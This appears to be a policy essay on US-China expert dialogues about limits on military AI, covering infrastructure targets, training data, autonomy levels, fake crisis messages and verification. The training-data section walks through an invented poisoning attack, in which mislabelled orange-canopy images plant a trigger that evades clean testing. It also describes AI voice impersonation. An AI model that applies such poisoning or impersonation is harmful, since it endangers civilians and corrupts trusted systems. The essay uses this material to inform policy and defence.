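In 2020 John Allen asked whether AI-enabled weapons needed new limits on their targets and training data. Fu Ying wanted to prohibit certain AI decision aids, and Colin Kahl later proposed protecting crisis messages from AI-generated fakes. The US and Chinese teams have not publicly adopted any of these ideas as a joint rule, and the two governments have not made an agreement on them.

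### Hospitals, dams and power grids

Allen did not say which targets he meant. The American organizers were more specific in April 2024, when they suggested in a Brookings publication that official talks examine AI systems that could help someone launch cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids or air traffic control. They called this an area of "mutual vulnerability" but did not present it as an agreed list of forbidden targets. The attacker they worried about could be a criminal gang, which a promise between two governments would not stop.

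A broad target ban would forbid each country to attack such places with any weapon that uses AI, whether a drone or a piece of malware. This would add little for hospitals, because the law of war already protects them from every kind of weapon unless someone uses them to harm the enemy. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes this law, says the law applies equally to AI. Dams have strong protection under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not ratified it. Power grids have the least protection, since an attacker may lawfully hit a power station that supplies a military base if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

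A ban would therefore change the most for power grids, but it could backfire. Suppose one grid supplies both an air base and a city. A commander who is barred from using AI-enabled malware to switch the grid off for a night might bomb the substation instead, and the city could lose power for months. A ban on attacking the grid by any means would avoid this, but it would no longer be specific to AI.

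AI creates a distinct danger, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake. A pilot who mistakes a hospital for a barracks bombs one hospital, but if faulty software makes that mistake because of the roof, 500 drones running it could attack every building with a similar roof. Fu doubted that existing AI could reliably tell military from civilian targets. Xiao Qian points out in the report by Xiao and colleagues that AI also makes sophisticated hacking easier, so more people could attack hospitals, and they could attack more hospitals at once.

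Engineers could easily build part of a target ban into drones and missiles by loading the coordinates of fixed sites, such as dams, as places the weapon must never strike. A newly opened field hospital would be harder to protect, and coordinates would not help against malware that spreads between networks.

Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, wanted to go much further. At a Brookings event in January 2025, he proposed the slogan "no harm to citizens" and rejected the term "collateral damage", although the law of war accepts some civilian deaths. He also hoped AI would bring the danger of war directly to the leaders who choose it, which would probably worry governments that fear a strike on their leadership.

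The experts affirmed existing law and agreed only that people who develop or operate AI-enabled weapons should be trained in that law and held accountable for following it. Officials may still be more likely to take up infrastructure than the other subjects. In July 2026 Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, said that AI-amplified cyber threats and possible threats to critical infrastructure seemed to be the most pressing issues for the planned official dialogue. But American military leaders and lawmakers have accused China of increasingly targeting US infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop, so a discussion of future restraint could easily become an argument about past hacking.

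### Training data

Fu suggested that militaries should obey international law when collecting training data, gather at least a certain amount of it, and label it accurately. These are mostly quality standards that a sensible military would want to meet anyway.

Requiring a minimum amount of training data would not guarantee that the data covers what a model needs to recognize. A model could be trained on a million pictures of warships and still be poor at recognizing fishing boats. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario, discussed by Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, in which a military decision aid misidentified civilian vessels without enemy interference. The experts listed gaps in its training data among the causes. More data may not be available either, because militaries have difficulty finding or creating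 relevant examples, according to Afina and Grand-Clément's *Bytes and Battles*.

The agreement against data corruption that Allen asked about would forbid attacks that fool a system "into thinking that civilian targets are military ones or vice versa". Here is an invented example of how that could work:

1. A navy trains a model on 100,000 images to tell fishing boats from missile boats.
2. A rival's hackers secretly add 500 images of fishing boats with orange canopies, and give each the label "missile boat". The model learns that an orange canopy means a missile boat.
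3. Engineers test the model on 10,000 clean images. It used to get 98% right. Only 20 of the images show orange canopies, so even if it now gets all 20 wrong, its score falls only to 97.8%. The engineers approve it.
4. In a crisis, 60 fishing boats with orange canopies sail toward one of the navy's destroyers. The screen shows 60 missile boats.

A test on orange canopies would have exposed the problem, but nobody knew to run one. Unlike an ordinary decoy, which fools a sensor once and in one place, poisoned data will make the model repeat its error wherever the navy uses it.

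The fishermen in this example may well be the hackers' own countrymen, but a government might still endanger them to make its rival waste missiles or commit an atrocity in front of the world. Usually, though, it would gain more by making its missile boats look like fishing boats. That resembles camouflage, which the law of war allows. The law does forbid pretending to be a civilian in order to kill an enemy, but lawyers could dispute whether this covers training the enemy's computer to mistake missile boats for fishing boats. A ban on making civilians look military would be easier to accept because it would restrict far fewer of the ways armed forces hide.

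Existing law requires the destroyer's captain to do everything feasible to check a target before firing, but no treaty deals specifically with the government that poisoned the data. That government might not need to hack anything, because it could post false photographs or ship-tracking records online and wait for its rival to collect them. Dong Ting, another contributor to the report by Xiao and colleagues, expects future influence operations to aim less at people and more at machines in roughly this way. The drafters of any ban would have to decide whether it covered public data.

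Xiao and Zhu report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the experts who discussed training data recognized each other's perspectives, which is well short of agreeing on a limit.

### Decision aids and levels of autonomy

Fu also wrote that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". She wrote this right after a sentence about what both teams agreed on, so she may have meant it as a shared view, but Allen's account of the agreements does not include it.

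Taken literally, the rule would ban every AI decision aid. Fu herself wrote that AI cannot accurately reflect human capacities such as responsibility. If "cognizant" only means able to discuss risk, the rule would ban almost nothing, because any modern chatbot can discuss the risk of war. A more useful version might forbid commanders to use a system that recommends strikes without estimating civilian harm and showing how uncertain the estimate is, though the estimate could still be wrong.

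No treaty specifically bans such aids. Under existing law, the commander who acts on the advice is still responsible for the attack. The Chinese and European experts suggested a more modest step than a ban: slowing AI-assisted decisions enough for people to use their judgment at critical stages.

The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by how much they may do without a person. The five levels were semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. These names resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. Fu hoped the levels would make it easier to identify and protect the human role, but she did not define them or say which ones countries should forbid.

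Weapons are hard to place on a single scale because autonomy varies in several ways at once. The American glossary from Brookings cites a framework that separately measures the complexity of the mission and of the surroundings, and the system's independence from humans. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles over open sea is very independent but has a narrow task. A drone that plans its own search of a crowded city, then asks permission to fire, has a far harder task with less independence. It is not obvious which deserves the higher level or which is more dangerous. The drone could also move up a level mid-mission if it lost contact with its operator and had permission to continue.

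By 2024, the Chinese team's glossary had replaced the five levels with two categories, "unacceptable" and "acceptable", from an official 2022 Chinese paper. Tsinghua CISS lists five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills regardless of the target, and it learns in ways that humans cannot predict. An "acceptable" weapon stays under human control, lets people intervene at any time and complies with the law of war.

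The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. Few militaries would want such a weapon. Some weapons also fit neither category. A drone that hunts enemy radars by itself and can't be recalled is not unacceptable, because it doesn't kill indiscriminately, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can intervene. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

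The glossary treats autonomy in reconnaissance drones as harmless because they do not kill anyone. This seems too generous, since a drone's mistaken report could lead someone else to fire. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since proposed testing and assessing AI by level of risk. Risk is probably a better basis for a rule than autonomy, because a risk rating can reflect the consequences of a mistaken report.

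### Fake messages in a crisis

In his Brookings article, Kahl proposed, as an idea to explore, that neither country use AI to "simulate or manipulate" communications in official political and military channels, and that the two agree on ways to verify text and voice.

AI can now imitate a particular person's voice well enough to hold a conversation. An American admiral in a standoff near Taiwan might get a call from someone who sounds like a Chinese commander and says his ships will open fire in ten minutes. Under an agreed procedure, the admiral would hang up, call back on a number that both sides had set in peacetime, and ask for a one-time code. Each side could also sign its written messages digitally, so that the recipient's computer could check who sent them and whether anyone had altered them. These checks would not show that a message was true, because the real commander might be bluffing.

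The procedure would be more valuable than the promise. A promise binds only Washington and Beijing, while a callback or a signature also exposes a fake from a third country or a teenager. It works even if neither side trusts the other, and it costs both militaries very little. (A government could use a fake message to lull its rival before an attack, but nobody would believe its real messages afterward.)

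The law of war permits many tricks, including false information, but forbids faking a surrender or a flag of truce in order to attack. It offers little protection to a crisis hotline in peacetime.

Kahl's proposal may not cover a fake video of a president on social media, because the video never enters an official channel. Dong worries more about this case. Someone can make a convincing video in minutes, but experts may take days or weeks to prove it is fake, and by then both governments may have responded. Dong suggests that the two governments use existing crisis channels to consult for a few hours before reacting in public, and that they make each country's technical labels for AI-generated content readable in the other.

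Dong cites the precedent of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments later used the line during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. It settled none of their disputes, but in Dong's view it more than once gave leaders a few hours to think. Those hours could be harder to get now because, as Dong concedes, a leader can hardly ask an angry public to wait.

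Qi Haotian proposes an equally narrow channel for establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, fake or spreading, without trying to settle who is to blame. Each side would quickly send a few facts, such as when the anomaly happened, which sector it affected, how sure officials are about its source, and any signs of forgery.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have worked through scenarios that included AI-enabled disinformation, according to Jacquelyn Schneider. But Dong wrote in June 2026 that the subject had "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries, and that it usually came up as an accusation.

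### Why officials chose the launch pledge

No participant appears to have explained publicly why these limits drew less official attention than the launch pledge, but several have made relevant comments. Dong's point about accusations helps explain the neglect of disinformation. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cyber specialist in the dialogue, similarly said that governments accuse each other of breaking rules for cyberspace because they cannot easily check one another's behavior. Sun Chenghao advises both countries to deepen the military principles they already share before rushing into more substantive talks. That advice favors the launch pledge, which both countries have already endorsed.

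The other possible reasons for the neglect of these proposals are inferences. Brookings' roadmap for official talks recommended choosing specific problems and setting aside "intractable issues and nebulous concerns". Human control of a nuclear launch is specific, whereas officials could spend months debating what it means for software to be cognizant of responsibility. Diplomats may also have seen little need for a new rule on hospitals, which the law already protects. In *Nuclear weapons and poison pills*, Magnier reported that before the 2024 talks both countries were wary of limiting themselves in ways that would help the other. A promise not to attack power grids or corrupt a rival's data could help the other country, while the launch pledge ruled out nothing that either military was known to want. These reasons explain the neglect of Kahl's proposal much less well, since it is specific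 and would require little of either country. It may have been neglected because it is too new.

The experts' agenda has also shifted. At their February 2026 round in Munich, they concentrated on what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks, and how to deal with misuse by non-state actors (CISS 2026). These topics could include a criminal gang's use of AI to attack a hospital, but they do not obviously include what the two militaries may target.

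## Verification, secrecy and military advantage as shared obstacles

Satellites that can count missile silos cannot detect the software that tells a drone when to fire, so Washington and Beijing would depend heavily on each other's word under any of the proposed limits. Both also want to keep their military software secret, and neither wants to give up an advantage AI might bring.

### Two drones that look the same

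If one American drone needed an operator's approval to fire and another of the same model could choose its own targets, neither a Chinese satellite nor an inspector walking around them could tell them apart. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that an autonomous vehicle's sensors may be visible while its algorithm is not. Even reading the code might not help, because machine learning can produce software that, according to *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), the most talented engineers cannot decipher.

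Even if inspectors could confirm that both drones need approval to fire, the drones' owner could install different software as soon as the inspectors left, much faster than it could build another missile.

Colin Kahl's Brookings article calls the underlying difficulty of verification a "double-distinguishability problem". Civilian and military networks may use the same AI software, so a program that finds security flaws could be used to protect a bank or prepare an attack. Outsiders can also hardly tell which military drones and satellites use AI. As AI spreads, inspectors would have to check almost every system.

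Even if inspectors found AI, this would reveal little about compliance, because most of the proposed limits allow it and depend on what a person does. Kahl's pledge on routine encounters, for example, allows software to track a fighter but requires a human to approve firing on it. An inspector would have to determine whether a person had that authority and used it.

### What inspectors would learn

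An inspector who reads targeting software to confirm that it waits for approval might also discover which ships it fails to recognize. Kahl warns that this much openness could create security weaknesses and fears of spying, and so discourage governments from making agreements at all. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see the same tension as a reason arms control is so rare. The tension is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place, as with a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

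Governments faced a similar problem in 1963 when negotiating a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because inspections provided both assurance and opportunities for espionage. Each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept and, as Daley notes, did not come from science. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

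In October 2025 American diplomats told a UN committee that AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements" (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). AI could help analysts search satellite images, but better analysis can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless, so an inspected country may hand over less. Daley expects its rival to respond by demanding more, which makes the inspected country more worried about spying. This problem matters less for data about ships at sea, which both navies already watch, than for data from inside a nuclear command network.

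Mittelsteadt suggests narrowing inspections so that inspectors could examine the part of a drone that releases weapons, while its sensors and operating system could stay closed to them. Inspectors would trace every instruction that could reach the weapons. If any could come from a closed part, they would assume that AI might be able to fire the weapons.

To detect later changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the code that would be different if anyone altered it. But a hash shows only that something has changed, and militaries update software for many innocent reasons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* warns that continuous monitoring could backfire if a routine update on the eve of a conflict looked like cheating. Tracing an instruction to a human operator would not show whether the operator had thought about it or simply approved whatever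 appeared on the screen.

Monitoring the computing power used to develop advanced AI is more practical, because data centers are large and use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers ways to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, without intruding on smaller ones. But running a trained model generally takes much less computing power than training it, so these methods could miss the software aboard a patrol boat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that some dangerous military AI may have no easily detected facility. It raises the speculative idea of chips that lock if used to operate a military drone. Neither military is likely to want its own drones to contain chips that could disable them in battle.

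### What each side could check

The three main restraints differ in how much a rival could observe without inspectors:

| Restraint | What a rival could observe | What it could not reliably observe |
|---|---|---|
| Launch pledge | Published policies and official statements | Whether a person would really make the decision |
| Non-interference pledge | Physical attacks and any intrusions it finds in its own networks | Undiscovered intrusions, who was responsible, and whether they used AI |
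| Limits on autonomous platforms | Where craft go, how they maneuver and whether they fire | Whether a person approved a shot, or what the software would do in a new situation |

The launch pledge is the hardest to check because, even after a launch, the victim might never learn whether a person had ordered it. The non-interference pledge is more practical to check in one respect, since the country it protects can search its own networks without asking permission, though finding nothing would not prove that no one had broken in.

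Rules for autonomous craft are the easiest to verify, and governments could make them easier still by limiting physical features. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that countries worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban weapons on all small drones, however autonomous they are. Several Cold War treaties took this approach, limiting whole classes of missiles because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But militaries would also have to give up weapons that nobody was worried about.

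It also takes a long time to show that an autonomous craft is reliable. If one meets a rival's ships 100 times without wrongly firing, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3% per encounter, at a 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03). Confirming a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. A major software update could make much of that record irrelevant.

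### Is a promise worth anything if nobody can check it?

A pledge that cannot be verified can still be useful if cheating brings little benefit. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, part of the 2021 final report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, concluded that joint pledges to let only humans authorize nuclear launches would not be verifiable but could still be stabilizing. A country that believes its rivals are not automating launch decisions has less reason to do so itself.

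The commission called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning fits a more hopeful case that game theorists call an assurance game. These invented scores show the difference, with higher scores being better for the government making the choice.

| Situation | Government's choice | Score if rival holds back | Score if rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
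| Assurance game | Build | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Build | 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the assurance game, a side that holds back scores 3*p* on average, and a side that builds scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so a promise that makes each side a little more confident in the other's restraint could be enough for both to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that builds scores 3*p* + 1, which is always higher than the 3*p* from holding back, so a promise changes nothing unless the other side can detect and penalize cheating.

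Automated nuclear launch probably resembles the assurance game, or an even easier problem, since most governments would not want such a system whatever their rivals did. Hacking a rival's command network or fielding a better drone swarm may be closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because the side that does it alone could gain an advantage in a war.

### The Chinese military's two refusals

Gregory Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published in 2022 by the Washington think tank CSIS, he disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing the risks of AI during his time there. Both times, the Chinese military refused to allow the subject on the agenda.

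This first-hand account is much more direct than most evidence about Chinese decisions, but it comes from one side, and from someone who wanted the world to know that "China is the one refusing to talk". He didn't give the dates of the requests or any reasons the Chinese officers offered.

Chinese officials and scholars, meanwhile, had been calling for such talks in public. In 2021, the US commission suggested that Chinese experts' active participation in Track II dialogues might signal a desire for official ones. Gregory Allen's account is a reason to be cautious about that inference, because professors' enthusiasm in unofficial meetings may reveal little about what generals will agree to discuss.

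The foreign ministry cannot fully speak for those generals either, because it belongs to the government and China's military belongs to the Communist Party. In June 2026 Ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control, according to AsiaOne, but his statement does not show that the military has put the principle into its orders. Xi leads both organizations, so his endorsement of the launch pledge should carry more weight, but outsiders still cannot see whether or how the military has carried it out.

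Gregory Allen suspected that China had little incentive to take part, since it already got credit for calling for dialogue and the United States was already publishing a great deal about its own safety work. China may also be reluctant because discussing how AI fails means discussing its own weaknesses. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials said talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This gives Americans a good reason to attend, but would do little to reassure Chinese officers.

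The two governments have made some progress since 2022. In May 2026 Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS mentioned "newly revived military-to-military talks" and urged the two presidents to use them to work out principles for military AI. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the proposal for a way to report AI incidents later came up at a September meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both men mainly handle economic matters, and no public account shows that the Chinese military has agreed to the discussion it twice refused.

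A channel helps only if someone answers it in time, and an AI incident might leave only minutes to respond. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose work AsiaOne cites, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She explains that Chinese officers wait for the top leadership to decide on a response, which may take days.

### Technology controls and mistrust

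Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua center, argues in the Brookings collection that the two countries are caught in a security dilemma, in which each makes the other less secure by trying to protect itself. She cites Washington's declared aim of winning the AI race, its tighter export controls and its trade blacklist of Chinese companies. She writes that China sees these measures as an attempt to contain its AI development and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. Chinese officials similarly argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

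The complaint has some basis. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses export controls as one way to limit dangerous AI, predicted that American restrictions on advanced chips, if successful, would "effectively lock China out of the most advanced AI capabilities". Beijing could therefore easily see a plan to verify an agreement by tracking chips as a disguised export control.

Xiao writes little about how Chinese secrecy feeds American mistrust. Gregory Allen complained that the US government knew very little about how China's military tests its AI or prevents accidents. Xiao considers rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", but this would be slow if each country waited for the other to begin. More practically, she suggests that the two countries recognize sensitive areas where cooperation is not feasible, stop expanding them, and exchange safety principles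 and practices in other areas.

### The fear of being bound more than the rival

Many American skeptics expect the United States to keep its promises and China to break them. The US commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons partly for this reason, writing that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Yet it also wanted both countries to promise human control of nuclear launches. These positions are consistent because the United States would lose a useful weapon under the ban but almost nothing under the launch pledge.

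The fear that limits would bind the United States more than China is reasonable, because Congress and the American press are more likely to expose a broken promise than any institution in China is. Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behavior without restricting American capabilities. This answers the objection for promises that match existing policy, but not for stricter limits, such as requiring human approval for every shot in a peacetime encounter.

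Some American proposals might give Beijing the opposite worry, that an agreement would restrict China more than the United States. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wanted the official dialogue to seek safety agreements that would probably limit how China develops AI and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

### The declaration that neither country joined

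This wariness extends to non-binding promises. At the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that the principles covered human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, robust testing, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Support later rose to 45 countries, including Britain, France and Pakistan, according to *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

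The United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM summit's document in 2023, and the United States also endorsed the second in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). An international commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, but the 2026 declaration left it out, so the two countries' refusals to endorse that declaration were not a retreat from the launch pledge.

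Neither government appears to have published its reasons for staying out. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, as relayed by Geopolitechs, does not explain why China could not endorse the text. According to the account, China's delegate supported human control of weapons and a role for the UN, criticized "the obsession with absolute military advantage", and said that China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces.

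The nearest American explanation concerns a different document, the broader UN resolution on military AI that the United States opposed in 2025. Explaining their vote, American diplomats said they would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called their country the "gold standard" for its use, but they also welcomed discussions outside the UN. REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, is outside the UN, so this objection does not fit it well.

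According to Geopolitechs's summary of an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, Washington did not want rules to slow its deployment of AI, while Beijing doubted vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the declaration would entrench Western dominance. Jin thought the difficulty of verification had deterred both governments. His explanations are plausible, but they are not an official Chinese account.

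The choice of forum is also a problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two countries disagree about the UN's role in governing AI. Direct talks between them avoid that dispute.

### Steps that need less trust

#### Promises made alone

A government can announce a limit on its own forces without waiting for a rival, as the United States did in 2022 when it promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Such a promise does not bind anyone else, but it can influence what other countries consider normal. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) urged Washington to work with its closest allies to widen support for its declaration on military AI. By May 2026, 54 other countries supported the declaration's principles, but their support did little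 to solve the problem with China.

The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* argues that unilateral steps work best when they have few domestic downsides and serve the country's own priorities. For example, the United States could announce that its armed uncrewed boats will not fire in peacetime if they lose contact with their operators. American commanders have their own reasons to want this policy, and Chinese crews could see over time whether the boats followed it. But Washington could reverse it overnight, perhaps without telling anyone.

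#### Testing

The 22 testing practices in the experts' December 2024 white paper are useful even if a rival ignores them. CNAS lists testing in conditions as close to real operations as possible, preparing for enemy attempts to deceive the system, and looking for new hazards before using it in a new setting. A navy that followed this advice would not assume that a patrol boat tested off California was ready for the crowded Taiwan Strait, and would be less likely to start a war by accident.

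The experts also want governments to publish parts of their testing procedures. Kahl similarly suggests that the two militaries exchange testing principles and documents about their procedures, but not code. Sharing these would reveal less than an inspection, although it would not prove that anyone had followed the procedures. Better testing can also produce a more effective weapon, so American officers may hesitate to help their Chinese counterparts improve their testing.

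#### Investigating accidents

One of the 22 practices is to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" and fixing their causes. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a forum, modeled on the two militaries' existing maritime talks, that would include consultation and review after an incident. Sun Chenghao suggests keeping detailed records of cases in which an AI system's decisions differ from what its operators expected.

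Such records would be most useful if a rival could believe them. If a Chinese drone ship hit an American vessel, Beijing might produce a log showing that the operator had ordered it to turn away. American officials would suspect that someone had written the log after the collision. If each side regularly gave the other a hash of its sealed logs, it could later open the relevant log and show that nobody had changed it since. The hashes would not reveal what the logs said. A government could still record false information, but it would have to plan to do so before the accident.

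#### Measures that survive cheating

Kahl uses the term "no-regrets" for measures worth taking even though they are hard to verify. They include a shared list of the ways military AI can fail and standard procedures for contacting the other side when it does. A government that adopted these procedures would lose little if its rival never used them.

Lonergan suggests judging the dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 by a similar standard. They are confidence-building measures, which can reduce misunderstanding between governments that remain rivals. It makes little sense to treat them as arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement and do not limit either country's AI. A government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would have to check the message against its own evidence and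 should not lower its defenses because of an apology alone.
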